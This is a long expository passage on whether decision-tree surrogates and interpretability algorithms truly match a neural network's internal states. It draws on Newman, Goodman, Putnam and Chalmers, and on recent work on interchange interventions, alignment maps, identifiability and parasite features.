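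This repair is much easier to make for neural networks. Russell could not inspect unperceived events, but anyone with a network's weights can find out which units feed which others, and what happens to the output when a state changes. For example, a network with the same hidden units as the two-unit XOR network, but with h₂ as its output, computes AND. It has the same three hidden states, linked by *Next* in the same way. If *Yes* means "leads to output 1", *Yes* holds of (2,1) here instead of (1,0), so the counter no longer matches. But if *Yes* can be any set of states, we can choose the set that contains only (1,0), and the counter, which computes XOR, then "matches" a network that computes AND.

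A bare structural match is easier to obtain with a large network because the network has far more states than a small decision tree has nodes. We can pick any states, one for each node, and define a relation on them that branches exactly as the tree does.

### Counting shared properties

Similarity has the same problem, since any two things share some property. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", Goodman (2020) argues that counting shared properties doesn't help, because any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two.

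His argument treats every set of objects as a property, namely the property of belonging to that set. With n objects there are 2ⁿ sets. A set that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such sets for any two objects.

For example, take four of the models from the last section: the two-unit XOR network, the counter, the decision tree and the even/odd surrogate. They form 16 sets. The network and the counter belong together to four:

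- the set of just those two;
- those two and the tree;
- those two and the even/odd surrogate;
- all four models.

The network and the tree also have four sets in common. For any pair, another four sets contain only the first model, four contain only the second, and four contain neither. (Goodman counts 15 sets rather than 16 because he leaves out the empty one.) With equal weights, Weisberg's formula gives every pair 4/(4 + 4 + 4) = 1/3. The counter and the tree therefore come out equally similar to the network, even though only the counter mirrors the network's hidden states.

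Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this about predicates, the descriptions that things satisfy. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* reconstructs the proof, starting with the most specific descriptions available, such as the six results of rolling a die. Every other description, such as "lands on an even number", joins some of these with "or", so there are 2⁶ = 64 descriptions in total. A die that lands on two satisfies 32 of them. It shares 16 of those with a die that lands on three and 16 with a die that lands on six.

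In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) groups his theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was first examined before some date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Watanabe traces both the theorem and the puzzle to logic and language. People who take "grue" as a basic word will sort the same emeralds differently from people who take "green" as basic, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer either word.

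Here the crucial premise is that every set or predicate counts, and counts equally. Quine (1969) said that defining similarity by shared properties leaves us with the "unpromising task of settling what to count as a property". Blumson shows that several principled ways to shorten the list fail:

- If we remove properties that nothing has, the number that two things share stays the same, and so does the score of 1/3.
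- If we keep only the most specific descriptions, no two different things share any, so every score is 0.
- The philosopher David Armstrong allows properties formed with "and" but not with "or" or "not". Blumson, following John Bacon, argues that on this view each thing has at most one property, so every score is again 0.

Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered importance too, but thought it varied too much with context to support the distinctions philosophers wanted to base on it. Goodman's example is luggage at an airport check-in desk, where which bags are alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A passer-by may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the owner cares about destination.

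For surrogates this variation is less damaging, because the person who wants an explanation can say what the explanation is for. If they care about internal states, they might count only two properties: "computes XOR", which all four models have, and "goes through a chain of three states", which only the network and the counter have. The counter then scores 1 and the tree 1/2. If we replace the second property with "is either the network or the tree", the tree scores 1 and the counter 1/2. Nobody would want to count that property, but a bare claim of similarity doesn't exclude it.

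Goodman adds that once we have named the relevant property, the word "similar" is unnecessary. To say that two things are similar in having a property is only to say that they both have it. So instead of calling the loan tree similar to the bank's network, its builder could make the testable claim that both refuse everyone who earns less than £30,000.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that a structural match is easy to obtain even between processes, such as algorithms, where each step has to correspond. He claimed that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of states and rules that determine which state comes next. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that theory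 implies that rocks have minds.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument and then criticises it. Putnam's example is an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B.

1. Observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state never repeats, according to Putnam, because radiation from natural clocks in its surroundings keeps changing it.
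2. Divide the time into seven one-minute stages, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of physical states the rock goes through in each.
3. Define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

The method works for any other sequence of states, because we choose the groups after seeing what the rock did. It assumes that any collection of physical states joined by "or" can count as one state, and that a match need only cover what actually happened.

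Chalmers rejects the second premise. Many people would instead reject the first because a and b are unnatural, but he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out. His objection to the second is that an automaton's rules specify what *would* follow if the machine were in a given state, so a system implements the automaton only if the right transitions would also have occurred in other circumstances. Had the rock's surroundings been slightly different at 12:03, it might have moved to a state that belongs to neither a nor b. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, which is never used during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

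Putnam has therefore matched only a *trace*, the record of one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a reply to Chalmers, defends this weaker result, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. The distinction between a trace and an automaton matters for surrogates too, because a fidelity score on a fixed set of inputs compares only the surrogate's trace with the network's.

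### Clocks, dials and memories

Chalmers shows that his own requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set. This system implements every automaton without inputs, including transitions that never occur. The clock provides a reliable sequence, and the other dial positions provide spare sequences for any states that the actual run leaves out. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to be worth matching.

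Automata with inputs resemble neural networks more closely. Putnam conceded that a rock does not implement such an automaton, but argued that any system with the right outputs for its inputs does. If that were true, a surrogate that agreed with the network on every input would have the same internal organisation.

To see why this is implausible, Chalmers compares two machines. One outputs 0 for every number. The other works out at length whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Their outputs never differ, but surely the first machine doesn't test for primes. If we give the first machine a dial and a memory that records every input, each possible history of inputs leaves it in a different state. We can map that state to whatever state the prime tester would be in after the same history. All the required transitions then hold, even for inputs that nobody ever supplies, so the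 first machine implements the prime tester under the definition. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but says "it seems that we are stuck with it" as long as an automaton's states have no internal parts.

His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of separate components, with rules for how each component depends on the others and on the input. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and its transitions must follow the rules for every combination of component states, including combinations that don't normally occur. A memory of inputs no longer suffices, because no history of inputs would produce some of these combinations.

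Some strange systems satisfy even this definition. One example has three components, each of which records the complete previous state of all three. The system triples in size at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger than at the start. It could not exist for long, but Chalmers would still like to exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or causal relevance for the matched states, but leaves the details open.

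The other XOR network from the previous section shows what his reply achieves and why the separate regions matter. Its three hidden units are a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂) and c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is a + b − 2c.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden state (a, b, c) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,1,0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (1,1,1) | 0 |

Each input produces a different hidden state, so the hidden layer works like Chalmers's input memory. We can map each hidden state to the end point its input reaches in a tree that tests x₁ first or in one that tests x₂ first, or to the state its input produces in the counter. None of these maps is evidence that the network uses one algorithm rather than another. We could map the two-unit network's hidden states to the counter's states, but not to either tree's end points.

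Someone might claim that unit a holds the result of the tree's test on x₁ and unit b the result of its test on x₂. This claim fits every row of the table but fails the stricter requirement. If we give the network the input (0,1) and change a from 0 to 1, leaving the other units alone, the network outputs 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. A tree whose tests find x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 outputs 0, and the tree can never output 2. The match fails because the network computes c directly from the inputs and not from a and b.

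A defender of the tree could require c to change along with a in this case. That restores the right output, but by the same reasoning c must sometimes change along with b, so it belongs to both tests. Chalmers's rule about distinct regions forbids such sharing. He shows that without some such rule, a combinatorial-state automaton is no harder to implement than one whose states have no parts.

He also admits that the rule may be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same piece of data from one place to another. Neural networks give a stronger reason to relax it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that training tends to spread information over many units in overlapping patterns. A rule that assigned separate units to each part of an algorithm would exclude many matches that researchers have good reason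 to take seriously.

### Fixing the network's side first

Someone who says that a surrogate and a network share a structure could mean either of these:

- There is some relation among the network's states, and some map from those states to the surrogate's, such that the map carries the first relation onto the surrogate's relation.
- For *this* relation among the network's states, there is a map that carries it onto the surrogate's relation.

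Newman's argument shows that the first claim is true of any network with enough states, including the network before training, when its weights are random and its outputs are useless. The claim therefore can't help explain why the trained network refuses a loan. The second claim can be false, since the counter fails to match the AND network once *Yes* has to mean "leads to output 1".

An analyst has to choose the relation before looking for the match. If they try a hundred relations and report the one that fits the tree, the result will look like evidence for that particular relation, but it may support little more than the claim that some relation fits. Newman's relation of having names from different alphabets is perfectly definite, yet he picked it only because it joined the right pairs.

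To test the claim that the bank's network "checks income before debts", the analyst would first have to say what "before" means, perhaps that the result for income appears in an earlier layer. They would also have to say what counts as using that result, for instance that changing it changes the decision in the way the tree predicts. They could then run the network and might find that the claim is wrong.

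Even if the tree passed such a test, other descriptions could also be correct. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata at once, in different parts or at different levels of detail, and holds that each description can still be objectively true. The descriptions would be worthless, however, if every system implemented every automaton.

Even after fixing the relations, the analyst can still choose the map, including which internal states stand for "income below £30,000". Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem according to which this freedom is enough to make the match trivial again, even when it has to hold under interventions on the network.

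## Can any algorithm be matched to a network's internal states?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal states to try to work out which algorithm it runs. They propose an algorithm, specify which states represent its variables, and test the proposal by changing those states. This should answer questions that measuring fidelity can't, such as whether the bank's network uses the result of an income test. But the answer can depend on how freely researchers may match states to variables.

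### Swapping part of one run into another

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a small network that takes four binary inputs. It outputs zero, which means "yes", if the two comparisons "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. The algorithm they propose for it has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂.
- B₂ records whether x₃ equals x₄.

It outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. The network's first hidden layer has four units:

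ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The first two units are both zero exactly when x₁ equals x₂, so they are natural candidates to stand for B₁. The last two are candidates for B₂.

An *interchange intervention* tests the claim about B₁ using two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (0,0,1,0) and the source (1,0,0,0).

1. Run the network on the base. The hidden layer is (0,0,1,0) and the output is "no".
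2. Run it on the source. The hidden layer is (1,0,0,0) and the output is again "no".
3. Run the base once more, but replace its first two hidden units with the source's. The hidden layer is now (1,0,1,0). The later layers finish the computation and the output is "yes".
4. Do the same to the algorithm. B₁ is false in the source and B₂ is false in the base, so the two agree and the output is "yes".

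The network and the algorithm match in this case. The match doesn't come from copying the source's output, since both inputs produce "no" without intervention.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such trials in which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, sᵢ)].

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. This is the same formula as for fidelity, with interventions in place of ordinary inputs.

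IIA is a practical test for a more general relation, *causal abstraction*. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ a function that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

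So intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. IIA checks this only for final outputs and only for a sample of inputs, but it still requires much more than Putnam's match between a rock and a single run of an automaton.

### Alignment maps

In the equality network each variable has its own units. Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so researchers first re-describe a layer with an *alignment map* φ. This is an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates. They then assign some of the coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. To swap a variable, they

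- apply φ to the hidden states of the base and the source;
- copy the variable's coordinates from the source's list into the base's;
- apply φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations, and run the remaining layers.

In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a circuit stores only two values before its output. D₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step and then outputs. The circuit never stores whether x₃ equals x₄, but D₁ and D₂ together determine this, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the two comparisons agree. An invertible map φ can therefore turn (D₁, D₂) into (B₁, B₂), and with that map the circuit matches the two-comparison algorithm under every intervention on its variables.

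Geiger and colleagues call this a translation. In their view, one can describe the same system with different variables, depending on which interventions one allows. That seems reasonable for a circuit this small, where the missing comparison is so easy to recover. But the map adds a comparison that the circuit doesn't make separately, and the definition doesn't limit how much a map may add.

### A unit that the output ignores

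The two-unit XOR network could not be matched to a decision tree, because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) put it in the same hidden state. Adding a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of 0 leaves the output as h₁ − 2h₂.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

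All four hidden states are now different. The tree tests x₁ and then x₂. If we replace the result of its first test with the source's result and leave the rest of the base alone, the tree outputs s₁ XOR b₂, where s₁ is the source's first digit and b₂ is the base's second.

Let φ send each of the four hidden states to (x₁, x₂, 0). Since this fixes φ at only four points, we can extend it to an invertible function on all lists of three numbers. The first new coordinate will stand for the result of the first test. Take (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source:

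- φ turns the base's hidden state into (0,1,0) and the source's into (1,0,0).
- Copying the first coordinate from the source gives (1,1,0).
- φ⁻¹ turns this into (2,1,1), the hidden state for the input (1,1).
- The network outputs 2 − 2 = 0, and so does the tree, since 1 XOR 1 is 0.

The other 15 pairs of base and source work the same way. Each swap produces the hidden state that the input (s₁, b₂) would have produced, so IIA is 100%.

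But the output doesn't depend on h₃, the only unit that distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0). Deleting h₃ would leave the network's outputs unchanged but make the match impossible. The swap changes the output only because φ⁻¹ resets h₁ and h₂ using information that φ took from h₃. This link between h₃ and the output exists only in the map. The same φ also matches the tree that tests x₂ first, if we swap the second coordinate instead. So we can't infer from a perfect score which test the network performs first, or whether it performs either test.

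No linear map can do this. If φ is linear, the hidden state after a swap is a part that depends on the source plus a part that depends on the base. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so it too has the form p(s) + q(b). Now choose two sources, s and s′, whose first digits are 0 and 1, and two bases, b and b′, whose second digits are 0 and 1. Whatever p and q are,

[p(s) + q(b)] + [p(s′) + q(b′)] = [p(s) + q(b′)] + [p(s′) + q(b)],

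because the same four terms appear on both sides. But the tree requires 0 + 0 on the left and 1 + 1 on the right.

Rounding doesn't rescue the linear map. If we count any output above 0.5 as a 1, the left side may be at most 1 while the right side has to exceed 1. The 16 pairs of base and source divide into four groups like this one, and each group contains at least one error, so a linear map can get at most 12 pairs right, or 75%. One that reaches this limit uses the coordinates h₃, h₁ − h₃ and h₂, and lets h₃ stand for the first test. (Swapping nothing at all would score 50%.)

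This argument applies only when the output is a weighted sum of the layer we intervene on. If more non-linear layers followed, they could perform part of the computation that φ⁻¹ performed here, and a linear map might match more algorithms to the network's internal states.

### A match for every algorithm

One might dismiss the three-unit network as a contrivance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the same thing can happen in almost any network. Given any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention matches. This includes interventions that swap several variables at once, and ones that swap in values produced by earlier swaps. The conditions are:

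- *Countable inputs.* One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended.
- *Injectivity.* Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- *Surjectivity.* At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it without a tie.
- *Enough room.* The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
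- *Same outputs.* The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on every input.

The first condition holds for text and for digital images. The two-unit XOR network violates the second, injectivity, and h₃ restores it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely satisfy injectivity when their weights are random and their numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state. Surjectivity can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier work they cite suggests it rarely does in practice.

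Here is the idea of the proof for a single layer.

1. In ordinary runs the layer takes only countably many states. Choose φ so that each new coordinate, taken alone, has a different value for every one of these states. There are more than enough real numbers for this.
2. Each coordinate now identifies the whole hidden state, and therefore the input. The coordinate assigned to a variable settles that variable's value, and the leftover coordinates still record everything about the base.
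3. Swapping a coordinate creates a combination that no ordinary run produces, unless the base and the source had the same state to begin with. From this combination one could work out what the algorithm ought to output.
4. Choose φ⁻¹ so that it sends the combination to a hidden state from which the network gives exactly that output. Surjectivity guarantees that there is one. A small enough change to it leaves the output the same, so there are in fact uncountably many, and each combination can have one to itself. This keeps φ invertible.

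The proof then repeats the construction for the next layer. In effect, φ contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The later layers only have to turn the chosen state into the answer already picked. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that computes the same function as the network and is small enough to fit inside it. This restriction does little to narrow the choice of surrogate. If a loan tree agrees with the bank's network on every possible applicant, and the network meets the other conditions, the theorem guarantees a perfect causal match between the tree and the network's internal states. It also guarantees an equally perfect match for the tree that checks debts before income. If φ can be anything, Putnam's claim that the right outputs are enough to implement an automaton is very nearly true of neural networks.

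### Untrained networks and networks that fail the task

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from a limited amount of data. To see whether they could, Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and others had introduced. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. They compared three kinds of map and scored each on interventions it had not trained on:

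- The *identity map* leaves activations as they are, so each variable has to correspond to particular neurons. A search picks the neurons.
- A *linear map* multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them.
- A *RevNet*, or reversible residual network, is a non-linear network whose every layer can be undone exactly. Adding layers or units makes it more flexible.

Their main task was a harder version of the equality problem above, in which each x is a list of four numbers. The target network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. They tried to match it to three algorithms. The first makes both comparisons separately and then compares the results. The second stores only the result of comparing x₁ with x₂. The third stores only a copy of x₁ and does everything else in a single step.

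The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in all three layers. So a claim about where a network stores a variable, such as the result of a comparison, can depend on the kind of map used to look for it.

The algorithm that copies x₁ stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing between "yes" and "no", which seems to contradict the theorem. But when Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280,000 interventions to 1,000, the RevNet scored over 99% on it, whereas with the full set it never got above 55%. They conclude that the map probably exists but is too complicated for their RevNet to represent. This is slightly encouraging for anyone who wants to use IIA as a test, because the limits of a trainable map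 rule out some of the matches that the theorem allows.

The limits ruled out little else. Sutter and colleagues also applied the maps to an untrained network with random weights. For the algorithm that makes both comparisons, the most flexible RevNet still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer (the best of five runs). As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

They then turned to language models and the indirect object identification task. A prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with a phrase like "Kristi gave something to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task.

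With RevNets, the algorithm could be aligned with all four models. The match was perfect for every model before training, when the weights were random, and somewhat worse for the two small models after training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the hidden states of small models become harder for the map to separate late in training. The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave almost perfect IIA at every step, including step zero.

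A network can match an algorithm for a task it can't do. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives the right outputs. The match is possible because IIA measures only what happens after a swap, and a swap usually creates a hidden state that no ordinary run reaches. The score therefore hardly depends on the network's behavior in ordinary runs. Distributed alignment search also trains φ on the algorithm's answers, so φ can learn the task itself.

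One further test gives some grounds for hope. IIA was low on test prompts that had no names in common with the training prompts. The map had evidently learned something about particular names, which ordinary held-out prompts had not revealed because they reuse those names.

Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress much more closely, and came near a perfect match only after training finished. Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model encodes the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

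Linear maps can also succeed in a way that closely resembles the trick with h₃. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but feeds into nothing. A linear map can combine this idle unit with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping "gender" between prompts changes "is" to "are". The verb then appears to depend on gender, though it doesn't. They also trained linear maps on pretrained models and found such features in two tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition.

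### Several explanations of one small network

Simpler maps can cause trouble too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used much simpler maps, which pick out sets of neurons and specify which activations count as 0 and which as 1. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data uniquely determine its parameters, and asked whether the usual tests of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation.

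To answer this question, researchers trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR. They kept the networks small enough to search the possible explanations by brute force, which they did in two ways.

- *Circuit first.* A circuit is a part of the network that includes a path from inputs to outputs. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else removed and kept those that still gave every output correctly. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations.
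- *Algorithm first.* They started from a combination of gates that computes XOR and looked for sets of neurons that could stand for its intermediate gates with an IIA of 100%.

There are many candidate algorithms to start from, because different formulas can compute the same function. For example, XOR can be written as "x₁ or x₂, but not both" or as "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", and these formulas have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues count 56 ways to compute XOR with formulas up to three gates deep.

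For one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, they found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. Going the other way, they tried only two of the possible algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and between them they did so in 159 different ways. Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search for other gates and other sizes of network:

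| Network | Explanations, circuit first | Explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| The XOR network, hidden layers of 3 units | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median, hidden layers of 2 units | 38 | 8 |
| Median, hidden layers of 5 units | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match in the algorithm-first search. Simplicity did not single out one candidate either. If anything, the circuit-first figures are too low, because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

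In another respect, the large numbers exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. Many of the 45,543 explanations may be small variations on one another. The result with two algorithms is harder to discount because the algorithms have different intermediate steps and both score perfectly in the same network.

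These results are also weaker than Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because in some networks the search found no valid explanation. With plain maps a match can therefore fail, so finding one is informative, but it doesn't show that the matched algorithm is *the* one the network runs.

Training a network on several gates at once, which is more realistic, reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, possibly because the network then has to use its units more efficiently. Increasing only the network's size did not seem to reduce the number. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any. Nobody can run this kind of exhaustive search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that such models may behave differently,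 but they think anyone who expects the problem to go away at scale should explain why.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and nobody thinks mechanics has failed as a result. If two algorithms both predict what a network will do when someone changes its internal states, an engineer who wants to control the network can use either. But a person who wants to know whether the bank's network checks income before debts cannot learn this from the test if an algorithm that checks income first and one that checks debts first both score 100%.

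## Which constraints make a match informative?

A perfect score on interchange interventions is evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if the alignment map could have failed to match the two. Researchers can make failure possible by limiting the map, testing it on new cases, checking which states the output depends on, or running the same search where it ought to fail. They can also prove something about the outputs instead of matching internal states. Most of these remedies depend on an assumption about the network that may be false.

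### Limiting the alignment map

The three-unit XOR network shows how much a limit can matter. A non-linear map matched it perfectly to the decision tree that tests x₁ first, although its output ignores the one unit that made the match possible. With simpler maps, the tree does much worse over the 16 pairs of base and source:

| Permitted map | Best score for the tree |
|---|---|
| Identity (swap whole units) | 9 of 16 |
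| Linear | 12 of 16 |
| Any invertible function | 16 of 16 |

Swapping nothing would score 8. A researcher who allowed only identity or linear maps would therefore reject the tree.

Each limit rests on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter, Minder and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses. The *privileged bases hypothesis* is that single neurons carry meaningful quantities, so the identity map is enough. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that the quantities lie along directions or flat subspaces that may involve many neurons, so a linear map can find them. The *non-linear representation hypothesis* allows them to take any shape.

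There are good reasons to go beyond single neurons. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers who trained a network on the equality task found no sets of neurons that matched the two-comparison algorithm, but found a match after rotating the layer. One argument for stopping at linear maps is that the next layer computes weighted sums, so it can easily pick up information that lies along a direction.

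However, a network could use an algorithm and still fail the linear test. Suppose the bank's network records p = 1 if income is below £30,000 and q = 1 if debts exceed £10,000, but stores both results in one unit, as 2p + q. A second unit stays at zero, and later layers recover p and q from the first. With a non-linear map, a researcher can turn the pair (2p + q, 0) into (p, q) and then swap p alone. With a linear map, every coordinate is a multiple of 2p + q, so the researcher can't swap p without also swapping q. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't check income and debts separately.

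Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned a non-linear representation when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction stored the symbol's identity, and its order of magnitude stored the symbol's position in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation realises a causal variable, but this is weak evidence that no such model exists, since most of the research they list assumed linearity from the start.

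A compromise is to allow non-linear maps up to a certain size. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer reversible network matched the name-order algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. Reversible networks of one or two layers came to match it perfectly as training went on, so the smaller maps were more informative. But the theory of causal abstraction does not determine whether the limit should be one layer, two or eight.

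### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem that an unrestricted map can match any suitable algorithm to a network. They also accept that the network then implements every such algorithm, because on their account implementing an algorithm means that interventions on the system have the effects the algorithm predicts. The theorem guarantees this, and also that a researcher can change one variable without changing the others. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

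Their argument starts from what people want explanations for. Someone who cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one system at one moment, could hardly ask for more than a perfect match. But people nearly always observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do with other inputs, or after further training. Often they can't define the task exactly.

Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the two pairs are alike in being both matched or both mismatched. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A gerrymandered map with a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect success with arrows. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use states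 "native to how the system works", since new inputs are likely to engage those states.

One encouraging result comes from Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. This helped them predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered versions might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

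Testing on new cases also exposed some of the flexible maps in the last section, whose scores collapsed on prompts with unfamiliar names. But this constraint can't rule out the theorem's map, which covers *every* possible input. It only makes such a map harder to find from a limited sample. XOR has only four inputs, so a researcher who has used them all has none left to test on.

A spurious map can also generalise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked it for the sentiment. They trained a linear map to make the answer depend on whether the noun concerned food or entertainment, which has no bearing on sentiment. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives absent from the training set, swapping the noun's category still made the target answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer.

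### States that the output depends on

Another remedy is to require that deleting the matched states would change the network's outputs. The idle unit in the XOR network fails this test. But trained networks seldom contain units that do nothing, and a map can combine two directions that each have some function but no connection with each other.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It requires two directions. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. Pushing along a *steering direction* changes the output, for instance from "is" to "are".

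When a researcher swaps one coordinate under a linear map, the new hidden state is always

base + [r · (source − base)] w.

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the two states, and w is the direction along which it applies the change. Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers. The first is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The model outputs "are" if the second is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

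Now let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2). Swapping "gender" from the woman's sentence into the man's gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3),

and the verb becomes "are", because the map reads gender and writes verb number.

A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction. If that direction lies halfway between the two axes, the same swap gives (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". But if the model codes gender as −3 and 3, the swap gives (0, 2), and the verb is "are" again.

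Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove general versions of both results. A linear map can always produce a parasite if the two groups of inputs are compact enough compared with their distance from the output boundary. Compactness matters because a map that amplifies the difference between the groups also amplifies the scatter within them. A rotation can't amplify anything, so the two groups must also be far apart relative to the range of the steering direction. Allowing only rotations therefore excludes some parasites but not all.

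Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, applies a linear function to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. To make verb number depend on gender, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 50. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer had a log-odds score of 2.83 with these maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did just as well, scoring 2.53 against 2.46 for the maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether this means rotations also find parasites there.

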